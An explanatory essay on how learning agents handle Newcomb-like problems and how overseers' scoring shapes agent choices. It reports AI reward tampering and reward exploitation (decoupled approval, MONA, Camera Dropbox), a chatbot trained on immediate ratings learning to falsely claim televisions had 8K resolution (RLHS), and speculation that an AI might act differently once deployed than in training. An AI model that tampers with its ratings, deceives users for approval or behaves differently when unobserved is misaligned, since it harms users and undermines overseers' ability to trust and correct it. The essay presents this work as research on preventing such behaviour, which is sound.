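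She can also have the agent learn the value of whole policies, whereas both results concern agents that give each action a value. An agent that followed one policy for a thousand rounds, recorded the average reward and then tried another policy would measure 5 + 5p and settle on always taking one box. Bell and colleagues mention algorithms that learn to predict the return of a whole policy and would in principle avoid the problem, but they say it remains to be seen how practical this is. In the self-driving car example, each policy could take months to test, because other drivers may need that long to notice a change.

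### A gradient with the wrong sign

Some algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of choosing by Q-values. Bell and colleagues leave these policy-gradient methods to future work, but their Newcomb problem is simple enough to work out by hand. Let p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), where θ is the number that the algorithm adjusts. A small increase in θ raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). Since the policy earns 5 + 5p, the slope of its average reward with respect to θ is

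+5p(1 − p),

and an algorithm that followed this slope would learn to take one box.

The basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, changes θ in proportion to the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the action just taken. That slope is 1 − p after taking one box and −p after taking both. The average change is therefore proportional to

p × 10p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) × (−p) = −5p(1 − p).

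This has the correct magnitude but the wrong sign. At p = 0.9, the algorithm should increase θ at a rate of 0.45 but instead decreases it at that rate, until the agent almost always takes both boxes.

REINFORCE omits the effect of θ on the predictor because it treats the rewards for each action as fixed. Raising p makes the opaque box full more often, which raises the average reward at a rate of 10p(1 − p). Adding this term to −5p(1 − p) gives the correct slope. A designer who knows how the environment responds to the policy can add the missing term. This is easy for a predictor in a thought experiment, but for thousands of drivers she would need a model of how their expectations form.

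### Agents that never settle

Taking both boxes is at least a stable result. In other environments, the agent's policy never converges at all.

In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the agent will be tomorrow. In Bell and colleagues' version, avoiding Death is worth 10, and he chooses each city with the same probability as the agent's policy does. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability d, staying earns an average of 10(1 − d) and fleeing earns an average of 10d. The only ratifiable policy is a fair coin toss, which is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

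An ε-greedy agent can't choose between the two cities with equal probability, because it always takes the action it currently rates highest with probability 1 − ε. By the theorem, such an agent can't converge to any policy if it keeps exploring while ε shrinks towards zero. It favours Damascus until enough bad days have lowered its estimate for Damascus below the one for Aleppo, then favours Aleppo until the same thing happens there. With ε = 0.1, it earns 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8 on average.

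Bell and colleagues also studied how often such agents take each action in the long run. They proved that if these frequencies converge in a single-state problem, all the actions with a positive frequency must be equally good when the agent takes them with certainty. A traveller whom Death can predict with certainty earns 0 in either Damascus or Aleppo, so an agent could spend half its days in each city. These frequencies would match the best policy, but the agent would earn almost nothing, because Death would correctly predict its location on nearly every day.

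A softmax agent can choose each city half the time, so it has a better chance. In an asymmetric version of the problem, meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5, and the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Bell and colleagues simulated softmax agents whose temperature, 1/β, fell at various rates, with 20,000 runs for most rates. They counted a run as successful if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds, since an agent that always goes there earns only 5. Agents that cooled slowly enough reliably learned the right mixture. The success rate changed abruptly at the cooling rate where the temperature falls with the square root of the number of rounds.

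Slow cooling isn't always enough, however. Bell and colleagues constructed an environment, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy gives each of three actions a probability of 1/3, but any small departure from it grows. The expected reward for action i is

π(i + 1) + 4 × 13³ × π(i) × (π(1) − ¼)(π(2) − ¼)(π(3) − ¼),

where π(i) is the probability of action i, action 3 is followed by action 1, and the second term counts only if all three probabilities are at least ¼. If the agent chooses the actions with probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, they earn about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The likeliest action pays best, so the agent makes it likelier still. Once one probability falls below ¼, only the first term is left, and each action is worth the probability of the next one. The agent then has a reason to change its policy wherever it goes. Bell and colleagues proved that a softmax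 agent that keeps exploring while its temperature goes to zero almost surely never converges here.

They built this environment for the proof, but suspect, without having proved it, that the same thing happens in a simple game. In their loss-averse version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent chooses with the same probabilities as the agent, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Neither softmax nor ε-greedy agents settled down in five simulated runs each, and the ε-greedy agents switched between moves at longer and longer intervals.

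A failure to converge isn't necessarily bad for the designer. In the loss-averse game, the only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns −3 on average. An agent that plays rock every time always draws and earns 0. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01, the value used in the simulations, plays its current favourite 99% of the time. Whichever move that is, the agent earns about −0.09, much more than it would if it converged.

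### Training a language model against copies of itself

The main theorem of Bell and colleagues also covers agents that estimate Q-values with a neural network, provided the estimates become accurate, but their simulations used simple problems with two or three actions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tests whether reinforcement learning also changes how Kimi K2.6, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answers questions about decision theory.

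Each of 32 prompts described a choice that the model and a copy of it would make separately. In one, two market stalls could hold their prices or slash them. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 points (10 in some prompts) and the other loses 1. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the situation.

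At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15, subtracted the group's average score and reinforced the answer in proportion to the difference. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so its score is (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47. A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so its score is (2 × 12)/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes Kimi more likely to defect.

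With these payoffs, a defecting answer scores 17/15 more than a cooperating one, however many answers cooperate. Training therefore makes defection more common, and this lowers the group's average score step by step, because the average equals the fraction that cooperate. If all 16 answers cooperate, each scores 1, which is also the average, so training changes nothing. It also changes nothing if all 16 defect and score 0. Because scores are compared only within a group, the first group's higher scores have no effect on training.

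This happens with or without subtracting the average. If the model cooperates with probability c, cooperating earns 2c − 1, defecting earns 2c and the policy as a whole earns c. REINFORCE on the raw scores would change the policy at an average rate of −c(1 − c), but the true slope is +c(1 − c), so the sign is wrong, as in Newcomb's problem. One of the researchers explains in the comments that subtracting the average only reduces the noise.

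The training had converged on defection after 70 steps. The researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as it had been before the training. They also tested it on 130 questions from DTBench, a benchmark of attitudes to decision theory. Kimi's answer changed from one that fits only EDT to one that fits only CDT on 24 of these questions, and changed the other way on 2. Kimi also answered yes in 18 of 20 samples when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, compared with none before the training.

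Most of the 24 changed answers concerned situations similar to the training, such as those with copies, predictors or several parties. Only 3 were about abstract questions, as were both of the answers that changed the other way. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that Kimi's abstract views changed, and the open question about the correct theory provides much more. When asked about a survey in which most respondents favoured taking one box, Kimi sided with CDT in 12% of samples before the training and 25% afterwards, which is some further evidence of a change.

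The researchers work out that whether EDT recommends cooperating in these games depends on what the model believes about its own tendencies. If Kimi thinks it either always or never cooperates, then cooperating is proof that its copy will too, and EDT recommends it. Suppose instead that Kimi considers every value of c from 0 to 1 equally likely. Cooperating then raises its estimated probability that the copy cooperates to 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3. Cooperating is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting. Kimi mostly argued for cooperating by appealing to "superrationality", the idea that identical reasoners will reach the same conclusion.

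The researchers say they have shown only that this effect is possible. They chose the setup to make the effect easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on such obvious prisoner's dilemmas. In more general training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, although there may also be far more of that training. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in that case, and developers might easily override it by training the model towards their preferred decision theory. They also note that stronger models have so far been less inclined towards CDT.

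One commenter suggested that a model asked about decision theories mostly gives the answer it thinks the user wants to hear. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog, discussing a related argument, questioned whether behaviour learned in training would carry over to deployment. An AI that understands its situation could conclude that its actions give it evidence about the environment in deployment but not in training, and so choose differently once deployed.

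A designer who wants copies to cooperate can also change the score. If each copy receives the sum of both copies' points, each gets 2 when both cooperate, 1 when only one does and 0 when neither does. If the other copy cooperates with probability c, cooperating earns 1 + c on average and defecting earns c, so ordinary training favours cooperation. The designer can do this only if she controls the score of every copy, which she may not if another company has deployed the same model.

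### Plans with several steps

The agents above don't need a model of the environment. If a designer instead gives an agent a model and lets it plan, she chooses its decision theory when she writes the planning rule. Everitt and colleagues worked out the options for an agent that acts many times.

In their model, the environment has a hidden state, such as the contents of a box or a parasite in the agent's body, which may influence both the agent's actions and what it observes. Before each action, the agent predicts its next observation, adds the utility of that observation to the value of what follows, and takes the action with the highest total. The versions differ only in how the agent makes the prediction:

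- An action-evidential agent treats its next action as evidence about the hidden state.
- A policy-evidential agent also treats everything it would do later as evidence.
- A causal agent uses only its past actions and observations as evidence, and considers only the effects of its next action.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent that considers its whole future policy would make the same predictions as the ordinary causal agent, so it isn't a distinct fourth version. Later actions can't affect the next observation, and a causal agent doesn't treat its planned actions as evidence.

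They programmed all three and ran them on five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb's problem with a contract on offer | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb's problem with a chance to look first | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
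| Kitten | Doesn't pet it | Doesn't pet it | Pets it |
| Kitten, with a doctor available | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet it | Doesn't see the doctor, doesn't pet it | Sees the doctor, pets it |

The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. Under the contract, taking both boxes leaves the agent $1,000 worse off than taking only the opaque one, so the predictor will expect it to take one box, and the agent ends up with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. An evidential agent would take one box anyway, so it saves the fee. But it refuses a free look into the opaque box, because once it knew the contents, its choice would no longer be evidence of them and it would take both boxes.

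The doctor can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. A policy-evidential agent reasons that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign of good health and stays at home. An action-evidential agent draws that conclusion about its health only when a kitten is in front of it, so it sees the doctor first.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by the utility it obtains. They conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is good enough, because causal agents do worse in the Newcomb problems and evidential agents do worse in the kitten problem. They add that their causal graphs leave out logical connections, such as the one between two copies of the same program.

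The designer's description of the problem can matter as much as the planning rule. She may treat the contents of the opaque box as a hidden state settled in advance, or as chance in the payoff that follows the action. Both models can give the same probabilities for actions and observations. The evidential agents behave the same way in both, but the causal agent takes both boxes in the first model and one box in the second. Everitt and colleagues say there is still no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

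### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

Two newer proposals try to build the connection between policy and environment into the agent. The first is infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others developed for agents whose models can't include a full description of the world. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for problems with a single state.

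The agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and otherwise keeps a set of unweighted hypotheses. It values each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis in the set, and follows the policy with the highest value. Wyeth and Hutter used a similar worst-case rule for histories on which a model breaks off. The agent also needs a special learning rule, under which it keeps a record of the value it expected from histories that an observation rules out. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

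In the Newcomb test, the transparent box held 1 and the opaque box held 10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's policy with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The agent learned the best policy in each case, taking one box when the accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns 9 on average and always taking both earns 2.

This result provides little evidence about learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent had nothing to learn and no unweighted hypotheses to be pessimistic about. It took one box because it compared whole policies, and an agent that compared whole policies by their ordinary expected reward would have done the same.

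In another experiment, the agent did have to learn. It chose between two slot machines, one that paid 1 with a probability of 0.7 and one that paid 1 with a probability of 0.3, without knowing which was which. The world could be safe or risky, and only in a risky world did the machine that paid more often also have a small chance of making the agent lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to the two kinds of world. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that did, and measured regret, which is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

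| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected value. Using Thompson sampling instead barely helped the agent with the wrong expectation. But a Bayesian agent with the right expectation did just as well in risky worlds as the infra-Bayesian one. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 comes from using the worse machine 99 times. Once it had learned which machine gave higher rewards, it avoided that machine because that was the one that might be trapped.

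Worst-case choice therefore protects against a badly mistaken designer, but it gives up a lot if she was right. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent handles only a finite number of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and that they are still extending it to tasks with several steps.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a different design. A standard agent predicts what it will observe after a given action. The proposed agent also predicts its own actions, and its beliefs are about whole "universes", each of which describes both the environment and the agent. It still plans by predicting what will follow each action, but the action counts as evidence about everything else in the universe, including other agents.

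The paper presents this as an alternative to the law of effect. An agent that repeats what worked in the past assumes that the future will be similar, but other agents are learning too, so the past may be a poor guide. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, an agent that models itself can recognise that the copy will reason as it does. Choosing to cooperate is then evidence that the copy will also cooperate. The paper describes this reasoning as evidential. It works only if the agent's model links the two choices, for instance by attributing both to the same program. If the model represents them as separate draws with a known probability, the agent's choice gives no information about the copy's, as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem.

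The main theorem assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the true universe is among the hypotheses the agent considers. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities. The researchers prove that a group of such agents converges, up to a small error, to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others.

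The grain of truth condition is hard to meet, because each agent's hypotheses have to include universes with other agents that are modelling it. The researchers construct an idealised agent, an extension of AIXI, whose hypotheses meet the condition and include all computable universes. It gives more weight to simpler universes, meaning those that take less information to describe. A universe with two similar agents is simpler than one with two unrelated agents, so this agent expects from the start that others will resemble it.

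Even with a grain of truth, agents in a subjective equilibrium can hold false beliefs about actions they never take. An agent that always defects gets no evidence about what would happen if it cooperated. It may go on believing that its copy would take advantage of it, which makes defecting its best response. The researchers also define an objective equilibrium, in which agents respond to how similar they really are, but their convergence theorem covers only the subjective kind.

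## Deciding what the overseer looks at before giving a score

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's reward was the money it received. Often, though, an overseer has to judge how much good an action did, sometimes without seeing the results. Her judgement is an expected value, which she can calculate evidentially or causally. So when an agent maximises her score, two decision theories are involved, the one the agent uses to choose its action and the one the overseer uses to score it.

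### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed a design in 2014 that relies on the overseer's judgement of actions. In *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, he describes an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed. In chess, it looks for moves that Hugh would think are good, whereas a goal-directed agent looks for moves that win. Arthur plays a move only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how well he plays.

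Hugh doesn't have to rate every move himself, because Arthur predicts the ratings Hugh would give. The imagined Hugh can therefore spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, and can use assistants, computers or hindsight.

According to Christiano, one advantage of approval-direction is that the designer doesn't have to settle on a decision theory beforehand. A goal-directed agent with a bad decision theory might never correct it, but an approval-directed agent does whatever the overseer approves of when the problem comes up. According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, if the best current theory had plainly repugnant consequences, the overseer would rate acting on them poorly. But the overseer's judgement prevails only under certain conditions, which Oesterheld (2019) worked out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*.

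### A causal model of the score

Oesterheld's model covers a single decision, in which the agent takes an action, A. The world's history includes the action's causal past, which may have influenced the action, and its causal future, which may depend on it. The overseer sees the action and makes an observation, O, of the history. She may also have information, I, about how to score, such as values that the designer couldn't express in a form the agent can use. From these she calculates the reward, R.

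In Newcomb's problem, the causal past includes the agent's traits that the predictor studied, and the causal future includes the payoff. O is whatever the overseer observes about the money.

Oesterheld assumes that the score is an estimate of U, the designer's utility. Leaving out the extra information, the overseer can calculate it in two ways:

E[U | a, o] if she uses EDT, or

E[U | do(a), o] if she uses CDT.

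The agent, which wants a high score, also has two ways of comparing its actions:

E[R | a] if it uses EDT, or

E[R | do(a)] if it uses CDT.

The expression do(a) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and means that somebody sets the action to a from outside. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains it with equations that calculate each variable from its causes. To find what happens under do(a), one deletes the equation for the action, substitutes a for the action in the other equations, and leaves them otherwise unchanged. To condition on a, one keeps every equation and considers only the cases in which the action turns out to be a.

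In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, conditioning on the action gives evidential values of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Under do(a), the prediction doesn't change, so if there is a 50% chance that the million is there, the values are $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

### When the overseer sees the money

Suppose the overseer sees how much money the agent got before she gives a score. If it got $1,000,000, she gives a score of 1,000,000 whichever formula she uses, because the action adds nothing to what she already knows:

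E[U | a, o] = E[U | do(a), o] = E[U | o].

The same is true if she sees only part of the outcome, provided the action would no longer change her estimate.

The agent still has to predict the score. If both it and the overseer use EDT, its expected score is

E[R | a] = E[ E[U | a, O, I] | a ] = E[U | a].

The last step uses the law of total expectation, by which the average of the estimates one would make after learning more equals the estimate one makes now. The agent expects 900,000 from one box and 101,000 from both, so it takes one. If the agent and the overseer both use CDT, the same calculation with do(a) in place of a gives E[U | do(a)], and the agent takes both boxes. The agent's decision theory determines the choice, because the overseer's two formulas give the same score once she has seen the money.

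### When the money is hidden

Now suppose the money goes into a hidden investment that benefits the designer, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, so she has to score the action itself. If she uses EDT, she gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, and either kind of agent takes one box. A causal agent does so because its choice causes the overseer to give a higher score, even though it can't put a million in the box. If she uses CDT, she gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, and either kind of agent takes both.

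The proof for an evidential agent with a causal overseer takes one line:

E[R | a] = Σ P(i | a) E[U | do(a), i] = Σ P(i) E[U | do(a), i] = E[U | do(a)].

The sum is over the possible values i of the overseer's extra information. This information is independent of the agent's action, so P(i | a) = P(i). The action is connected with the score only by causing it, so E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a], and a causal agent gets the same result.

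Oesterheld's results for all eight combinations, with the expected scores for this example, are:

| What the overseer sees | Agent | Overseer | Expected score for one box | Expected score for both boxes | Resulting theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money | CDT | EDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| The money | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| The money | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
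| The money | EDT | CDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| Only the action | CDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| Only the action | CDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |
| Only the action | EDT | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 | EDT |
| Only the action | EDT | CDT | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT |

Real overseers will often learn something from both the action and the results. Even a little information about the results can change the agent's choice. Suppose a causal overseer checks the money in a random 1% of cases and otherwise scores the action alone. An evidential agent then expects 0.01 × 900,000 + 0.99 × 500,000 = 504,000 from one box and 0.01 × 101,000 + 0.99 × 501,000 = 497,000 from both. It takes one box, although the overseer's causal theory recommends taking both. To prevent this, she would have to check fewer than one case in 800.

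### The causal overseer's dilemma

When the money is hidden, an overseer who accepts CDT will lead the agent to make what she considers a mistake if she scores it by her most accurate estimates of what it achieved. Causal theorists agree with evidential theorists about what to believe after a choice, though not about how to choose. Once the agent has taken one box, she therefore believes that it probably got the million. Her estimates are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, and an agent given these scores will take one box.

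The overseer can give accurate scores and accept the agent's choice, or she can give scores of 500,000 and 501,000, which she knows are poor estimates of what the agent achieved. Oesterheld suggests she might prefer the second, causal pair, because her main aim is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly. She can still keep the accurate estimates for her own records, as long as she doesn't train the agent on them.

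An evidential overseer doesn't have this problem, because the accurate scores also lead to the choice she wants. But if she can see the money and the agent uses CDT, it will take both boxes however she calculates the score. She can avoid this by giving the score before she looks.

### Scoring actions or results

Oesterheld concludes that a designer who wants to leave questions of decision theory to the overseer must have the overseer give each score before observing anything new about the world. The designer then doesn't need to know which decision theory the learning algorithm follows. If the overseer bases scores on both the action and its results, the designer has to make sure that the agent and the overseer follow the same theory.

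Oesterheld warns that scores given without seeing the results are less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. In Newcomb's problem, a score of 900,000 for one box never matches what the agent got, which was either a million or nothing. This mismatch alone needn't slow learning, since a steady score at the right average is easier to learn from than one that varies. The larger risk is that the overseer is wrong about the average. If she thinks the predictor is 90% accurate but it is only guessing, she will reward one-boxing forever, which loses $1,000 a round, and she can't learn of her mistake from the agent's experience.

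Scoring first also prevents an action from corrupting its own score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) uses this idea in an algorithm that doesn't make the agent wait for the overseer. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. Suppose the overseer rates working at 1 and pressing a button at 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. An agent rated on the action it takes gets 10 for pressing and 1 for working. If it asks about a separate action instead and presses the button half the time, the ratings average 6 for working and 5 for pressing, so it learns to work. The method depends on the corruption affecting all ratings equally. In simulated 3D environments, standard algorithms learned to tamper with their ratings, while the decoupled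 ones avoided tampering and still did their tasks well.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a more recent method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent maximises only its next reward, as if γ were 0. That reward includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can still learn long plans if the overseer understands why each step helps. In three test environments, with the same rewards for both methods, ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step plans that scored well but that the designers didn't want, and MONA didn't. Such plans came back when the researchers instead let a fixed model finish the task and used the result as the approval.

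Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The overseer can:

1. predict whether the action would help her to finish the task herself;
2. predict how useful it will be if the agent carries on;
3. leave the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team;
4. finish the task herself, perhaps in a simulator, and score the result;
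5. let the agent finish it in a simulator and score the result;
6. let the agent finish it in the real world and score the result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect that it will often be right for the overseer to assume the agent carries on when predicting the action's usefulness. Using a simulator doesn't avoid the choice between decision theories. The average result is E[U | a] if the simulator fills Newcomb's opaque box to match the agent's action nine times out of ten, and E[U | do(a)] if it fills the box independently of the action.

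If the overseer scores plans by predicting their results, the agent won't learn good plans that she can't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by her own foresight would have discouraged it. In Go, this would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. But where the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring plan that the overseer can't understand may be brilliant or bad, and she may be unable to tell which.

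Farquhar and colleagues found that even noisy foresight could work in a small grid environment, though the agent then had to plan more steps ahead itself. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in that environment with one trained on examples.

| Training | Behaved as intended | Exploited the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
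| MONA with a perfect overseer | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 11.9% | 0% |

With the learned overseer, the agent mostly failed at the task instead of exploiting the reward. But Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the short training may explain the poor result as much as the overseer does. Because the agent had learned so little, the absence of exploitation is also weak evidence of safety.

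### One decision and a finished model

Oesterheld's proofs cover a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy, but then the overseer has to score whole policies. If she scores one action at a time, the proofs don't cover the sequence, and Oesterheld leaves open whether the results still hold. It's also unclear what "the overseer uses EDT" would mean for a sequence, since the action-evidential and policy-evidential agents of Everitt and colleagues chose differently about whether to see the doctor. An overseer who learns from past results may score today's action before seeing its results, but those results can still change tomorrow's scores, and an agent that plans ahead may take this into account.

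The agent's model has to include how the overseer calculates scores and what she will see, but an agent that is still learning doesn't know either. If the overseer scores only actions, and does so consistently, the agent can find the better action by trying both. If she scores results, what the agent learns depends on the algorithm and on what the predictor can foresee.

The model leaves out logical links between copies of a program, as do the causal graphs of Everitt and colleagues. Oesterheld expects the results to extend to cases with these links, but hasn't proved it.

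### An overseer who knows less than the agent

The proofs also assume that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. She may know more, but the law of total expectation makes up for the difference in knowledge only if her scores are expected utilities. In an example of Christiano's, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse if he drives across it, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for staying, so he drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for staying and −100 for a collapse, driving has an expected score of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so Arthur stays.

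If the overseer knows less than the agent, no choice of scale will help. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes. *Abstract approval-direction* points out that the overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold it, given what the agent knows. But if the agent has seen the diamond in box A, and the overseer has only a vague reason to favour B, she will give B the higher score and the agent will take the empty box. If she had waited until someone opened the box, she would have given the right score.

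When the money in Newcomb's problem is hidden, the agent's choice still depends on the overseer's decision theory, but it also depends on her beliefs. An evidential overseer who wrongly trusts the predictor makes the agent take one box, even if the agent knows the predictor is unreliable. Sjölander labels each expected value with the model used to calculate it. In this notation, the agent maximises E[U | a] under the overseer's model, which may differ from E[U | a] under its own.

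Making the overseer more intelligent doesn't guarantee that she knows enough to judge the agent's work. In an example from Arbital's *Informed oversight*, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of her solutions don't match the agent's part, so she can't tell whether it belongs to a correct one. The agent can show her the rest. This doesn't work if she wants a picture without a hidden message, because the agent could prove that there is a message by revealing it but can't give a short proof that there isn't one. She could look at how the agent produced the picture, if she understands enough about how the agent works.

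The agent may also influence what the overseer believes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A shopper's true utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A language model played the shoppers and rated the advice. When it rated the advice straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but true utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to falsely claim that televisions had 8K resolution. When the model rated the advice after a simulated purchase and its outcome, both satisfaction and true utility rose. Delayed ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

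The simulated outcomes helped because they didn't depend on the chatbot's claims. Farquhar and colleagues reply that such hindsight addresses a fault in a single step but can bring back unwanted multi-step plans. They prefer to keep scores based on foresight and help the overseer judge each step in other ways. The two experiments are compatible because the agents could influence different things. The chatbot could mislead the shopper about a television but couldn't change its resolution, so the result was a better guide than the shopper's prediction. An agent that works on a task for a long time may be able to shape the results themselves, and then a prediction made beforehand may be harder to manipulate.

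If an overseer waits for real results before giving a score, the agent's own decision theory again determines its choice. This matters little for a shopping assistant whose advice nobody is trying to predict.

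## Fitting the reward to an agent of limited ability

A causal overseer may give an agent scores that she knows are poor estimates, because they lead it to the choice she wants. A designer can have a similar reason to reward an agent for things she doesn't care about. A different reward may get her more of what she wants if the agent is too limited to do well when she rewards it for that directly.

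For example, the short-sighted agent on Sunehag and Hutter's line of six positions valued a trip to the right end at −1.5 and stayed where it was, although the designer would have gained from the trip. She could give it a reward of 0.5 for each position it enters for the first time, instead of making it optimistic. With the agent's γ of 0.9, the five rewards add about 2.05 to the value of the trip, so the agent goes, even though the designer doesn't care how many positions it visits.

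### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg turned this idea into a general design problem. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, notes that a reward normally has two uses: the designer judges the agent by it, and the agent chooses its actions by it. Sorg separates the two. The designer keeps her own utility U over histories and picks the agent's reward from a set 𝓡 of available rewards by solving

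R* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[U(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩].

Here M is the environment, G(R) is the agent with reward R, and M⟨G(R)⟩ is the distribution of histories h that the agent produces in the environment. The designer chooses the reward whose resulting behaviour scores highest on her own utility. If 𝓡 includes her own reward, the solution is at least as good for her as giving the agent that reward.

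Singh and colleagues first posed the problem in 2009 for animals, with evolution as the designer and fitness as the utility. Sorg repeats an example from economics, that many people fear even a snake they know to be harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart and may die learning by experience, so a dislike of all snakes can serve fitness better than a dislike of being poisoned.

An unlimited agent would not need such help. Whatever its reward, an agent ends up following some policy, so the designer's expected utility can't exceed that of the best policy. An unlimited agent with her own reward already finds that policy, and no other reward can improve on it. Any gain must therefore come from the agent's limits. (An agent that discounts the future more steeply than she does counts as limited here, as the one on the line did.)

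### Experiments with foraging agents

Sorg tested this on a simulated agent that looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. One worm is always at the end of a corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible, so her own reward is 1 per worm. The agent can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching a worm can require planning 8 steps ahead, so an agent that plans fewer steps sometimes finds no reward in any direction and moves at random.

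Sorg added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for an action the agent last took in the same situation c steps ago. Repeating an action immediately earns no bonus, while repeating one after 10 steps earns 0.9. With suitable weights on the worm and the bonus, the agent searched the grid systematically until a worm came within range. The bonus helped at intermediate planning depths, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. It made no difference at depth 0, where the agent doesn't use its reward, and from depth 8 the designer's own reward was already optimal.

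In another experiment, the agent could plan arbitrarily far ahead but couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's location, and it didn't remember where it had looked. With the designer's own reward, it tended to get stuck checking the same place and did much worse than an agent that moved at random. The same kind of bonus largely fixed this.

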